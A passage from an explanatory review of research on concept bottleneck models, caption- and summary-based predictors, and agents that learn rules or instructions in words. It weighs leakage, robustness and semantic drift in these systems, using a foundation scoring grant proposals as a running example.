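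Saralajew and colleagues then had several kinds of classifier predict the species without the pictures, using only the original labels for the same 112 attributes. The best got 37.5% right. A concept bottleneck model that was trained on the species-wide labels and predicted the attributes from the pictures got 72.6%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit on accuracy from these attributes, because the annotators made mistakes and a graded score can legitimately record that a beak is only slightly curved. Still, the difference is too large to credit to the named concepts without further evidence.

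One possible source is a bypass around the concept scores. A variant called the concept embedding model gives each concept a vector of numbers as well as a score, and its final step can use the vectors. Saralajew and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the scores alone, and it reached 69.7%, against 76.9% for the full model. When both were trained on the original labels instead, they reached 52.2% and 67.5%. Someone who read only the scores would have missed much of what the full model's decision depended on.

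The ordinary concept bottleneck model got nearly all of its accuracy from the scores alone, so most of the extra information had to be in the scores. To trace how it got there, the researchers trained a series of networks that scored each concept from smaller and smaller parts of the picture. They then held the scores fixed and again fitted a simple classifier to predict the species from them. Accuracy was 72% when the network could use nearly the whole picture for each score, 43% when each score had to come from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9.

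The result for the 33-pixel patches is close to the 37.5% that the original labels support, which suggests that much of the accuracy lost by narrowing the view had come from clues elsewhere in the picture. Some of the drop, however, occurred because small patches also make it hard to recognize shapes and patterns, and accuracy on the concepts themselves fell from 95.8% to 90.4%. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that switching to networks with a narrower view may have changed more than the view. Their test of joint training is easier to interpret because they kept the same 33-pixel network and added a loss on the species. Accuracy on species rose from 43% to 55%, while accuracy on concepts fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

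Even with small patches, a score could come from the wrong part of the bird. When the network learned from species-wide labels, its scores for body features peaked near the body only 18% of the time, while its scores for head features peaked near the head 80% of the time. The head is a good clue to the species, so the network used it to predict features of the body, wings and tail. With the original labels, the figures were 46% for the body and 59% for the head.

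The researchers also blurred the body part that a concept named. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it half as much. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a person who checked the score would have seen almost no sign of why.

The foundation would make a similar mistake if it asked reviewers who already knew the results to score old proposals. A reviewer who knows that a project failed may well remember the plan as infeasible. A model trained on those scores could learn to predict whether a project succeeded, even though its output is labeled "feasibility".

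Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that some leakage may be necessary for good accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Saralajew and colleagues agree. But any accuracy gained through leakage comes from the unnamed information, so it isn't evidence that putting a judgment into words improves it.

### Adding a penalty on information

A direct way to test the regularization argument is to tighten the bottleneck and see whether accuracy improves. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. They adapted the information bottleneck objective to the concept layer, using the penalty β I(X; C) to limit how much the concept scores C reveal about the picture X, and applied two versions of the penalty to six kinds of concept model.

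Accuracy rose for all of them on the bird photographs. On aPY, a more varied image collection, the accuracy of a joint model with graded scores rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network with no concepts. On a set of animal photographs, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The penalty also lowered a measure of how much stray information each concept score contains.

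If lower leakage were the reason for the higher accuracy, the two should change together. These are the bird results for three of the models, with the version of the penalty that estimates I(X; C) directly:

| Model | Species accuracy | Leakage (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores, joint training | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Yes/no answers, joint training | 65.0% → 65.5% | 4.31 → 2.56 |
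| Yes/no answers, independent training | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.77 → 3.69 |

The largest gain in accuracy came with almost no change in leakage. Galliamov and colleagues also estimated how much information the models kept about the pictures, and found that some plain models kept less than the ones with the penalty. They suggest that the plain models compress too indiscriminately and lose useful features. If so, the penalty did not help in those cases by restricting the models more. They also tried six penalty strengths, but the results were inconclusive and showed no clear relation between the penalty's strength and its benefit. Adding the penalty also required small changes to the models, which could account for part of the gain.

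### Random words as concepts

Concept labels are expensive to collect by hand, so many recent systems generate them automatically. A language model lists phrases that describe each class, and a model such as CLIP scores how well each picture matches each phrase. These scores serve as the concept labels. Researchers can test whether the meaning of the phrases matters by replacing them with nonsense, as *Waffling around for Performance* did for classifiers without a concept layer.

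In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used either random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as the concepts for classifying photographs into 100 classes. Classifiers with either list still reached more than 85% accuracy.

This happens because, in many of these systems, the concept scores are weighted sums of the network's image features and the verdict is a weighted sum of the scores, which makes the verdict a weighted sum of the features too. Suppose there are two features, a and b, and two nonsense concepts whose scores are a + b and a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a, and half their difference is b. With enough concepts, the final step can likewise do anything it could have done with the original features, whatever the concepts are called, so the named layer is not a bottleneck.

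Tapli and colleagues then added a nonlinear step between the features and the concept scores, so the two stages no longer collapsed into one. Random strings now scored about 25 points lower than relevant phrases, so the choice of words clearly mattered in this version. But accuracy with relevant phrases was about 85%, which means random strings still reached roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The relevant phrases also came from a language model that had the class names, so part of their advantage came from information about the classes that the model added.

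As a control, the foundation could replace "novelty" and "feasibility" with arbitrary labels, train a model to match the resulting scores, and compare the accuracy of the two forms. If the arbitrary form did equally well, the names could not be the reason for the original form's success.

### When the backgrounds change

Concept models had their largest advantage over standard ones when Koh and colleagues pasted the birds from the photographs onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. In the test, the researchers shuffled the pairings, so robins might appear on grassy plains. The standard model named the wrong species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent bottleneck models and 49.6% for the sequential one.

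Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each concept. Birds with black wings appeared against many backgrounds, so the background did not reliably indicate black wings, even though it perfectly indicated the species. The regularization argument predicts this kind of protection, since the concepts did not include the background. Even with this protection, the concept models misclassified almost half the birds, and their error rate on the concepts was about 7%, roughly double the rate on the original photographs.

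The explanation doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. Someone could divide the 200 species into two random groups, call one group "type 1", and repeat this to make 112 types. Each type would also appear against many backgrounds, so learning to predict the types should weaken the link to scenery in the same way. Real concepts may have an advantage because black wings look alike across species and a random group has no common appearance, but the experiment didn't test random groups. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust, and that the result depends on the kind of shift.

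Later studies disagreed about robustness to smaller changes. Sinha and colleagues found in 2023 that the concept scores themselves were fragile, while Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that concept bottlenecks could make verdicts harder to disrupt. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies measured different things. They used an image generator with its own concept layer, so they could either shift the generator's internal code slightly, which changes the image gradually, or flip chosen concepts and generate the picture again. They compared a standard classifier with a concept model built on the same underlying network, using only pictures on which the two had initially agreed.

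On the birds, the concept model changed its prediction slightly more often than the standard classifier at every level of both kinds of change. After one of 15 concepts was flipped, the concept model changed its prediction 45.0% of the time and the standard classifier 42.7%. After five flips, the rates were 80.1% and 77.7%, the only difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a second set with ten easily separated classes, each model changed its prediction only about 6% of the time, even after ten of 18 concepts were flipped.

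Under deliberate attack, the concept model was more robust than the standard classifier when the attacker altered the generator's internal code, but less robust when the attacker chose which concepts to flip. A bottleneck may filter out some irrelevant variation, but it makes the classification depend heavily on a short list of features that an attacker can target.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the verdicts were correct. A bird with five of its 15 listed features changed may look like another species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested only generated pictures, so their results don't show how well concept models would perform on photographs from a new source. The changed backgrounds are closer to the foundation's situation, because a cue that worked in the archive stops working elsewhere.

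### What the restriction costs

The measured loss of accuracy from a concept bottleneck varies widely. Koh and colleagues' joint model was only 2.4 points less accurate on birds than their standard model. In Galliamov and colleagues' experiments, a network without concepts reached 91.9%, while a jointly trained model that passed on only yes/no answers reached 65.0%. Koh and colleagues' joint model passed on graded scores and could adapt them to the task. Such scores can leak information that the concepts don't name, which can make up for a poor vocabulary, so the model's small loss doesn't show that the named concepts were nearly sufficient.

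Better image networks can also shrink the gap. Tapli and colleagues compared their concept models with simple classifiers that read the same image features directly. With an older network, the direct classifier reached 91.3% on the 100-class set and the concept model reached 82.3%. The concept model rose to 85.5% when it also learned to imitate the outputs of the direct classifier, which uses no concepts. With the strongest network they tried, the direct classifier reached 96.6% and the best concept model 96.1%. Tapli and colleagues say that models trained this way still need to be checked for leakage, so the half-point gap may understate what the named concepts leave out.

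How much accuracy the foundation would lose with a clean bottleneck depends on what it wants to predict. If it wants to predict the verdicts of reviewers who used a form with lines for novelty and feasibility, a model restricted to the same form may lose almost none, like the knee classifiers. But no one has established that the items on the form determine experimental results, so a model that predicts those results well through the form may be using its scores to pass along information about something else.

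## Experiments that replace the input with a written description

A free description can mention anything its writer notices, including important things that a scoring form may leave out. Several research groups have built systems in which one model describes a case and a second model decides from the description alone. The foundation would be doing the same if a model summarized each proposal and a judge read only the summaries.

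### What a description loses

Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, generated 150 pictures from short prompts with a Gemini image model and had another Gemini model describe each picture. The image model then drew a new picture from each description.

The descriptions were detailed. For a picture of a white creature with rabbit ears and small fangs, the model wrote more than 200 words, including the pink paw pads and the colors of the mushrooms. Yet the new pictures differed a lot from the originals. They scored an average of 0.355 on a measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure, where identical pictures score 1. Color was preserved better, with only about a fifth of the pairs crossing Kodathala and Vunnam's threshold for serious color loss.

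Some of this difference is due to chance, because an image model rarely produces the same picture twice. Kodathala and Vunnam did not measure how much two pictures from the same prompt differ, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the words. Much of the lost detail may not matter for a decision. A description can omit the position of every mushroom and still make it clear that the animal looks like a rabbit. Researchers have to test decisions made from descriptions to find out whether the descriptions include enough information.

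### Classifying pictures from captions

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) built a system that classifies pictures from their captions alone. For each collection of pictures, a language model listed visible attributes to describe, such as color, shape and texture. A ready-made model that can read images then used this list to write several captions per picture, usually five, with varying amounts of randomness. The prompt discouraged the model from naming the species or its wider group, and a filter replaced any such names with phrases like "the object". A text classifier learned to predict the label from a caption, and the system averaged its scores across each picture's captions.

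For each collection, the table compares this system with the most accurate concept bottleneck model that Cagliyan and colleagues list. Those models work from image features.

| Collection | Captions only | Best listed concept model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday classes) | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | 81.1% | 92.5% |
| Bird species | 76.9% | 86.7% |
| Dishes of food | 93.7% | 92.6% |
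| Flower species | 84.2% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 73.9% | 83.7% |

The captions did slightly better on food and worse on everything else, with a 15-point gap on flowers. Cagliyan and colleagues caution that the systems use different image networks, so the gaps do not measure the effect of words alone. They did not include an ordinary image classifier. In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, one such classifier reached 83.5% on the same bird photographs, about seven points more than the captions. Averaging over several captions probably also helped the caption system.

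Cagliyan and colleagues describe their design as free of leakage by construction. The captioner doesn't learn from the classifier's mistakes, so training can't teach it to encode information about the label in odd phrasing. But a captioner that recognizes a cardinal may mention a black face because cardinals have one, even if a branch hides the face in the picture. The filter removes the name "cardinal" but leaves the mention of a black face. The species-wide labels for the bird photographs caused the same problem in concept bottleneck models.

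The classifier responds to the content of the captions. Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 bird species it most often misclassified and added to each caption a phrase typical of the correct species. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. Because they chose the phrases knowing the right answers, the gain shows that a person can correct the system by editing its text, but it doesn't show that the original captions were accurate.

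### Keeping captions in ordinary language

A ready-made captioner may leave out details that a particular task needs. In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida therefore train the captioner and the classifier together, so that classification errors also change the captions.

This gives the captions a reason to drift from their ordinary meaning. Suppose the captioner writes "marmalade" for every Boeing and "zeppelin" for every Airbus. The classifier can learn this code and name the manufacturer perfectly, so the loss on the label is as low as it would be with true descriptions. To discourage such codes, Yamaguchi and Nishida keep an untouched copy of the captioner. For each training picture x, the copy writes a reference caption r, and training minimizes

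loss on the label − λ log p(r | x),

where p(r | x) is the probability that the captioner in training gives to the reference caption. If it starts to prefer "marmalade", the reference caption becomes less probable and the penalty grows. The captioner can still add details that help with the task, and λ sets how much this costs.

Training without the penalty made the captions much worse. On aircraft photographs, the original captioner scored 0.68 on a measure of how well a caption matches its picture. Training lowered that score to 0.47 without the penalty and raised it to 0.72 with the penalty. The captions produced without the penalty were also more than twice as unpredictable when measured with GPT-2, an older language model used to test fluency.

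The penalty also improved accuracy. On car photographs, the system got 86.6% right with no penalty, 89.5% with λ at 0.1 and 87.6% with λ at 1. The moderate penalty did best, as one would expect from regularization. Yamaguchi and Nishida also tried penalizing changes in the captioner's internal weights instead of its language, but this reached only 87.5%. Keeping the captions close to ordinary language seems to have helped more than keeping the captioner close to the original model.

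But the penalty could raise accuracy without removing any accidental patterns. During training, the captioner passes weighted mixtures of words to the classifier, because the correction signal can't travel back through a choice of single words. In use, it writes single words, and captions that have drifted into a code may suffer more from this switch. The classifier in these experiments could also see the picture, so the captions were not a strict bottleneck. When the researchers replaced the bird captions with random words, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 44.4%, still far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species.

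### The same captioner with and without the picture

Yamaguchi and Nishida also trained versions whose classifier received only the caption. They used the older BLIP and three versions of the much larger LLaVA. The table gives the results for BLIP and for LLaVA 1.6 with the Vicuna language model.

| Captioner and classifier input | Aircraft | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, caption only | 24.4% | 19.5% | 27.6% | 18.3% |
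| BLIP, caption and picture | 74.1% | 81.0% | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA, caption only | 68.6% | 82.3% | 86.7% | 73.7% |
| LLaVA, caption and picture | 82.1% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 74.4% |

Access to the picture improved accuracy every time, including with the other two LLaVA versions. With the version in the table, it added less than one point on ImageNet and more than 13 points on aircraft. This comparison tests the bottleneck better than one between unrelated systems, because the captioner and the training method stay the same.

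In theory, the bottleneck is unlikely to help here, because the systems learned from full training sets and were tested on pictures from the same collections. Cagliyan and colleagues ran their caption experiments under similar conditions, so neither study tests whether captions help when data are scarce or backgrounds change.

The good results with LLaVA captions may not require much of a description either, because the training has no rule against naming the species. If the caption contains "California gull", the captioner has already identified the bird, and the classifier only has to extract the name.

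### Summarizing what a student knows

A description can also cover a series of observations. In *Language Bottleneck Models* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025), one language model read a student's answers to mathematics questions and wrote a summary of what the student knew. A second model used the summary, without the earlier answers, to predict whether the student would answer a new question correctly. For comparison, the same language models made predictions directly from the full set of earlier answers.

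The researchers used invented students, whose errors followed known rules, and real students from Eedi, a British mathematics platform. Summaries of the invented students were based on 50 answers each and limited to 128 tokens, while summaries of the real students were based on 30 answers each and limited to 512 tokens. The figures are the percentages of new answers that each model predicted correctly.

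| Language model | Invented students, direct → summary | Real students, direct → summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 → 87 | 71 → 68 |
| GPT-4o | 85 → 80 | 66 → 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81 → 78 | 67 → 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 → 78 | 67 → 65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 → 79 | 58 → 62 |

For the GPT models, the summaries made no difference or lowered accuracy. The figures for real students are hard to interpret because those students got 68% of the questions right, so always predicting "correct" would have been at least as accurate as most of the models.

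The two Gemma models' apparent 16-point gain in accuracy from summaries of the invented students depends on where the cutoff between "yes" and "no" is set. Berthon and van der Schaar also report a measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a question the student gets right than to one the student gets wrong. For the larger Gemma model, it fell from 94% with the full record to 85% with the summary. The summary had discarded useful information, and the direct predictor mainly needed a better cutoff. In an earlier version of the paper, both direct Gemma predictors were about 79% accurate, so there was almost no gain from the summaries.

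Most of the loss came from writing the summaries. When GPT-4o was given a true description of an invented student, it predicted 98% of the answers correctly. One such student could do all four arithmetic operations but forgot to carry in addition, always rounded division down, and failed with negative numbers and with multiplication by 7. GPT-4o's summary mentioned the trouble with negative results and hinted at the rounding, but missed the problems with carrying and with multiplication by 7. English was enough here because the researchers had defined the students by rules that fit into a sentence. Real students may have habits that are harder to describe.

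Training can improve the model that writes the description. Berthon and van der Schaar rewarded a Gemma model for summaries that led to correct predictions. For invented students with three or more misconceptions, training raised prediction accuracy from 74% to 82%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. Unlike Yamaguchi and Nishida, they didn't need a penalty to prevent private codes, because the model that read the summaries did not change during training and so couldn't learn a code.

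### How length changes the result

Longer summaries brought accuracy closer to that of direct prediction. Berthon and van der Schaar illustrate this with an Eedi student who had answered 30 questions. GPT-4o wrote summaries of up to 128, 256 and 512 tokens and used each one to predict the student's answers to the same four new questions. It predicted two of the four correctly from the shortest summary and all four from each of the longer ones.

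The 128-token summary lists angle calculations, rounding and function machines (diagrams that apply operations to a number) among the student's weaknesses. According to the 256-token summary, the student could find the exterior angles of regular polygons but had trouble with angles on parallel lines. Someone predicting the student's answer to a polygon question would probably expect a mistake after reading the 128-token summary and a correct answer after reading the 256-token one. The 128-token summary may also contain an error, since both longer summaries list function machines as a strength.

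Four questions about one student are weak evidence, because a predictor that is right 66% of the time would get all four right about a fifth of the time. The summaries were also separate attempts, so a second summary at 128 tokens might have done better.

The 512-token summary names about 25 topics for 30 questions, so it is almost a list of the student's results. For the GPT models, direct prediction was generally at least as good as prediction from the summaries. A shorter summary might have helped by leaving out lucky guesses and careless slips, which are little help in predicting future answers, but any benefit was too small to make up for the useful details that the summaries lost.

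### The knowledge behind the words

Experiments in which the predictor sees only the written description are useful for measuring how much the bottleneck reduces performance. They are less useful for explaining an improvement, because the model that writes the description may add information that the direct predictor lacks.

Accuracy can depend heavily on which model writes the description. In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, a text classifier identified 5.5% of the birds from BLIP's captions and 75.2% from LLaVA's. Neither captioner had extra training on the birds. Both sets of captions were in English, so the improvement must have come from what LLaVA detected in the images, had already learned or could put into words.

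Readers can also answer some questions from what they already know, without using the description. In *What Makes for Good Image Captions?* (2024), a small Llama model given neither the picture nor a caption matched 41% of the reference answers to questions about pictures. *CaptionQA* (2025) scores captions by whether a language model can answer questions from them. It deliberately evaluates the caption and its reader together, so its scores include lucky guesses and general knowledge. A simple check is to give the reader a blank description, or one of a different case, and see how much accuracy remains.

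If the foundation used old proposals, the summarizer's training text might include reports of how the projects turned out, and its summaries could reflect those results without mentioning them. To avoid this, the foundation could test the system on proposals whose results appeared after the summarizer's training data ended. It should also have the summarizing model judge the full proposals directly, since a summary system that beats a weaker direct judge may do so because it uses a better model.

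## Experiments in which agents learn rules and plans in words

A rule description, unlike a summary of one proposal, could help the foundation's model judge proposals it has never seen. Researchers have tested this idea with systems that learn a task by finding a sentence that describes it and with agents that write themselves instructions before they act.

### Finding a sentence that fits the examples

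In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas and colleagues trained their system in two phases. In the first, it practiced on thousands of small tasks, each with a written description. One network, the interpreter, learned to carry out a task from its description. For instance, given a picture and the description "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", it estimated the probability that the two matched. Another network, the proposer, learned to guess a task's description from its examples.

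In the second phase, the system gets a few examples of a new task and no description. The proposer writes several candidate descriptions, the interpreter tries each one on the examples, and the system keeps the one with the lowest loss. The interpreter's weights stay fixed during this search.

In the picture test, the system saw four pictures that shared a concept and had to decide whether a fifth matched. In the string-editing test, it saw five words before and after an edit and had to make the same edit to a sixth. Andreas and colleagues compared the system with one that learned a vector of numbers for each task and another that averaged its internal representations of the examples. They also trained a version of the averaging system that also had to predict the descriptions during practice.

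| System | Pictures | String editing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for each task | 59% | 50% |
| Average of the examples | 64% | 62% |
| Average, with descriptions as auxiliary target | 64% | 59% |
| Search over descriptions | 70% | 76% |

The auxiliary-target version controls for added knowledge, because it trained on the same descriptions as the search system. The search system still did better on both tests, but its lead was small on picture concepts missing from the practice tasks. On a separate validation set, the averaging system got 62% of these right, the auxiliary-target version 69% and the search system 72%. Training on descriptions without a bottleneck therefore produced most of the gain on new concepts.

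In string editing, the gain depended on the number of candidate descriptions. The search system got 66% of the validation tasks right with one description, the same as the averaging system, and 80% with 100 to choose from. Putting the task into words helped because the system could write many guesses and check each against the examples. The averaging system had only one representation of the task, and Andreas and colleagues did not test a version that could generate 100 vectors and keep the best.

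The search system also worked with descriptions written as regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns, and got 76% right. Andreas and colleagues suggest that English may have done slightly better because people's wording varied. When the interpreter used the descriptions that people had written for the test tasks, it got only 75% right, partly because some of them were things like "I have no idea".

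The third experiment was a treasure hunt on a series of maps. In each task, the treasure lay in the same position relative to some landmark on every map, and the agent had to discover both by digging. It had practiced on 250 tasks with descriptions and expert demonstrations. For each of 50 new tasks, it sampled 100 descriptions, tried each for about ten episodes and kept the one that earned the most reward. Once it had settled on a description, its reward rose sharply and immediately exceeded that of an agent with learned vectors. Further training of its weights raised the reward again.

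The agent in this experiment had no examples to overfit, so words helped in a different way, by making its exploration more sensible. An agent that follows a randomly chosen instruction at least walks somewhere and digs, while one with randomly altered weights mostly does nothing useful. But no agent used the descriptions only as an auxiliary training target, so part of the advantage may have come from the knowledge in them.

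### One model instructs and another acts

A latent-language policy is an agent that first produces an instruction or plan in words and then acts on it. Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, built one for a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other's bases. They collected 5,392 games in which two people shared control of one side. One person typed instructions such as "build 3 dragons", and the other moved the units. One model learned to imitate the instructors by choosing among the 500 most common instructions, and another learned to imitate the people who carried them out. The second model also saw the state of the game, so information could affect its actions without passing through the instructions.

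The opponent was a model that had learned to imitate the moves in the same games without any instructions. The two-part agent won 57.9% of its games against this model. The model won 41.2% of games against a copy of itself, and the other games were losses or draws.

Hu and colleagues also replaced each instruction with an arbitrary code, so that "build 3 dragons" had no more in common with "build a dragon" than with "retreat". This version won 49.6% of games, achieving about half of the full gain. The codes had no linguistic structure, but they still reflected how people had divided the game into plans, information the opponent lacked. That half of the gain therefore probably came from added knowledge. The rest came from the words themselves, which let the model apply what it had learned from one instruction to others that shared its words. However, the coded version lumped all rare instructions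 together, so it had somewhat less information.

Reading the instructions as sentences helped more when there were more of them to choose from. With 50 instructions, the agent won 47.8% of games when the instructing model read them as sentences and 44.6% when it treated them as arbitrary codes. With 500, the agent won 57.9% and 43.1%, respectively.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to isolating the effect of words. Their agent learned to push colored objects around until a given statement about their arrangement was true. A computer program wrote and checked the statements. Another agent received each statement as a vector of numbers, produced by a network that could reconstruct every sentence perfectly from its vector. Both agents had the same information and rewards, so the comparison controls for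 added knowledge. Unlike sentences, the vectors weren't built from reusable parts.

The agent that read sentences completed an average of 21.5 instructions per episode, and the one that received vectors completed 6.3. Jiang and colleagues then held back every instruction with the word "red" in its first half. The score of the agent that read sentences fell from 20.1 to 8.1 on these instructions, and the other agent's fell from 7.5 to 0.8. The two drops are hard to compare because the agent that received vectors had learned so little.

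The sentences came from fixed templates, so another notation with a separate symbol for "red" might have worked just as well. Word order also mattered, since an agent that received the words without their order leveled off at about eight instructions per episode. When there were few instructions, arbitrary codes did at least as well as sentences.

Jiang and colleagues also added an upper level that chose one of 80 instructions and gave the lower level five moves to carry it out. This agent learned all three of their arrangement tasks. An agent without levels learned two of them, and two established methods that create their own subgoals learned none. But the systems used for comparison had no program to identify which statements were true. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions gave the agent substantial ready-made structure.

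### How instructions lose their meaning

Hu and colleagues' models learned by imitating people, so the models' instructions kept roughly their ordinary meanings. To play better than those people, such models have to be trained to win. But models trained only to win can develop private codes, as in Yamaguchi and Nishida's captions, so "build a dragon" can come to mean something else. Researchers call this semantic drift.

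Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, explain it with a very small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who can't see the shape, pushes a button. They win if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square. Let i be the probability that the instructor sends the correct instruction, and e the probability that the executor obeys its ordinary meaning. They win if both follow the convention or both reverse it, so

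P(win) = i·e + (1 − i)(1 − e).

Training moves i, the probability that the instructor is right, and e, the probability that the executor obeys, in the direction that raises the chance of winning. The slope of that chance is 2e − 1 with respect to i and 2i − 1 with respect to e, so the sum i + e changes in proportion to i + e − 1. Both probabilities rise to 1 if their sum starts above 1 and fall to 0 if it starts below 1. When they fall to 0, the pair still wins every game, but "push red" now means "push blue". This happens even if the executor initially obeys 70% of the time, provided the instructor is right only 20% of the time, because the sum is then 0.9.

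To counter drift, Jacob and colleagues add a second instructor, who uses the same executor for a game with the opposite rewards. If the executor obeys more than half the time, the first instructor does better by sending "push red" for triangles, and the second by sending it for squares. As the instructors learn this, both reward the executor for obeying. Jacob and colleagues prove that the executor can't drift if it starts out obeying more than half the time and the two instructors start out alike, though the proof covers only this simple game.

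They also tested the idea in the strategy game of Hu and colleagues. Some executors trained with one instructor on the original rules, while others trained on three versions of the game with different unit strengths and a separate instructor for each. To detect drift, the researchers paired each executor with an instructor that had only learned to imitate people. The table gives win rates against scripted opponents under the original rules.

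| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the imitating instructor |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three versions, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The middle two rows involve the same total number of games. The executor that played them all under the original rules won about ten points more often than the other when paired with its own instructor, but slightly less often when paired with the imitating one. Some of its skill evidently depended on an understanding it shared only with its own instructor.

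The meaning of "swordman" drifted more than that of most words. Executors often built spearmen when told to build swordmen, and Jacob and colleagues suggest this was because spearmen are slightly stronger in the game. A fluency check would not have caught the change, since every instruction came from a list that people had written.

### Rules that an agent writes for itself

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava and colleagues, journal version 2026) uses no human instructions. As the agent learns, the language model compares the best and worst of the agent's latest attempts and revises the rule.

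In three of the five tasks, the rule can be incomplete because it acts only through λ log π, the term added to the agent's own estimates of reward. For example, a rule for a maze might be "on red, go south." On a white cell, this rule doesn't favor any direction, so a language model that follows it should give all four about the same probability. The term then adds about the same amount to each, and the agent chooses by its own estimates. On a red cell, the language model might give south a probability of 90% and divide the rest equally among the other three directions. With λ at 0.25, south then gets an advantage of 0.25 × ln 27, or about 0.8. The agent will still go east if it has learned that east is worth at least that much more than south.

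#### A code with several solutions

In the first task, a speaker sees which two of five numbered balls are blue and can send only numbers to a listener, who tries to pick the blue balls. Any consistent code would work, but people prefer the one in which 3 means ball 3. Ordinary learners reached a high reward with arbitrary codes. Agents with written rules learned no faster, but they settled on the code that people prefer. Their rules improved from choosing action 4 for nearly every message to choosing the same number as the speaker.

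Srivastava and colleagues also made the speaker use a fixed, scrambled code, in which 1 might mean ball 3. The language model then wrote rules that listed the scrambled pairs one by one, and the listener learned faster than a listener that was always instructed to match the speaker's number. In this task, the rules determined which of several equally good strategies the agents adopted.

#### Mazes with colored hints

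The second task was a seven-by-seven maze. Red marked some of the cells where the best move was south, and blue marked some where it was north and then east. In a single maze, agents with written rules learned no faster than ordinary ones, but they learned faster when they moved to a new maze with the same color scheme. All the final rules included the hint about red, and 60% included the one about blue.

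The ordinary agent remembered a value for each location and could not see colors, so it could not carry the hints over. Comparing it with the rule-writing agent therefore mixes the effect of words with the effect of extra information. A third agent could see the colors and learned a simple weighted formula instead of a rule. It adapted quickly at first in the new maze but took longer to find a good route. Comparing the third agent with the rule-writing agent is fairer, although the language model also received the agent's previous moves, which it needs to follow "north, then east".

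When the researchers changed what the colors meant, the rule-writing agent adapted fastest, and the agent with the formula struggled. All the final rules included the new meaning of red, and half included the new meaning of blue.

Srivastava and colleagues also let the language model navigate with the final rules but no learned values. It never reached the goal within the time limit. Even an accurate rule was not enough without the experience it left out, so the agent's success depended on the learned values, which bypassed the verbal rules.

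They then gave a new maze to 50 students, who could see only the cells they had visited. Some got a rule from the agent, some got a map of a similar maze with the best move marked in every cell, and some got no help. Those with the rule needed the fewest steps. The map contained the same hints as the rule, but also many moves that applied only to the old maze, and the students had trouble picking out the useful part. This is good evidence that leaving information out can help, but weaker evidence that words help, since a map with arrows only on the colored cells might have worked just as well.

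#### Describing pictures

In the next two tasks, a speaker described a picture and a listener tried to recreate it. One task used colored shapes on a grid, and the other used bird photographs, which an image generator redrew from the descriptions. For the birds, the researchers rewarded getting either the color, the background or the species right. Higher scores mean that the new picture was closer to the original than to similar photographs that differed in the rewarded feature.

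| Source of the speaker's rule | Color | Background | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.69 | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| Best and worst attempts, labels swapped | 1.43 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Best attempts only | 2.64 | 1.78 | 2.51 |
| Best and worst attempts | 2.93 | 2.30 | 2.69 |

The rules helped on pictures that had not been used to write them. But the speaker without a rule had no information about what the researchers were rewarding, and its descriptions could be as brief as "a bird on a branch". A rule such as "Describe the bird's coloration accurately" supplied this information, which produced the gain. The experiment included no speaker that learned the same thing without words.

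Rules based only on the best attempts sometimes contained accidental patterns. One such rule was to describe what the bird was doing, a cue that was easy to state but didn't affect the reward. Including the worst attempts helped because they often shared the same pattern, which showed that it made no difference. The foundation's model should likewise study both failed and successful proposals before it writes a rule.

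People also benefited from the rules. Twenty crowdworkers recreated the shape pictures faster and more accurately from descriptions written under a rule than from the original descriptions. About a third still preferred the originals, which gave them more freedom. In the bird task, 12 people wrote the descriptions themselves, and those who had a rule produced significantly better results for color and species.

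#### Lifting a heavy bag

In the last task, a robot arm had to lift a heavy paper bag. A model that can read images suggested gripping the handles, as most people would, but a heavy bag can tear there. After comparing successful and failed grasps, the same model wrote rules that favored other places, such as the middle of the bag. Agents with these rules learned faster than an ordinary learner and did better with a new bag in a new location. They also did better than an agent with a rule the model wrote before it had seen any attempts.

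That last comparison controls for the model's general knowledge, because both agents used the same model. The agent with rules based on experience did better, so the lessons in those rules must have mattered. But the robot might have been able to use the same lessons in some other form.

### The missing bottleneck without words

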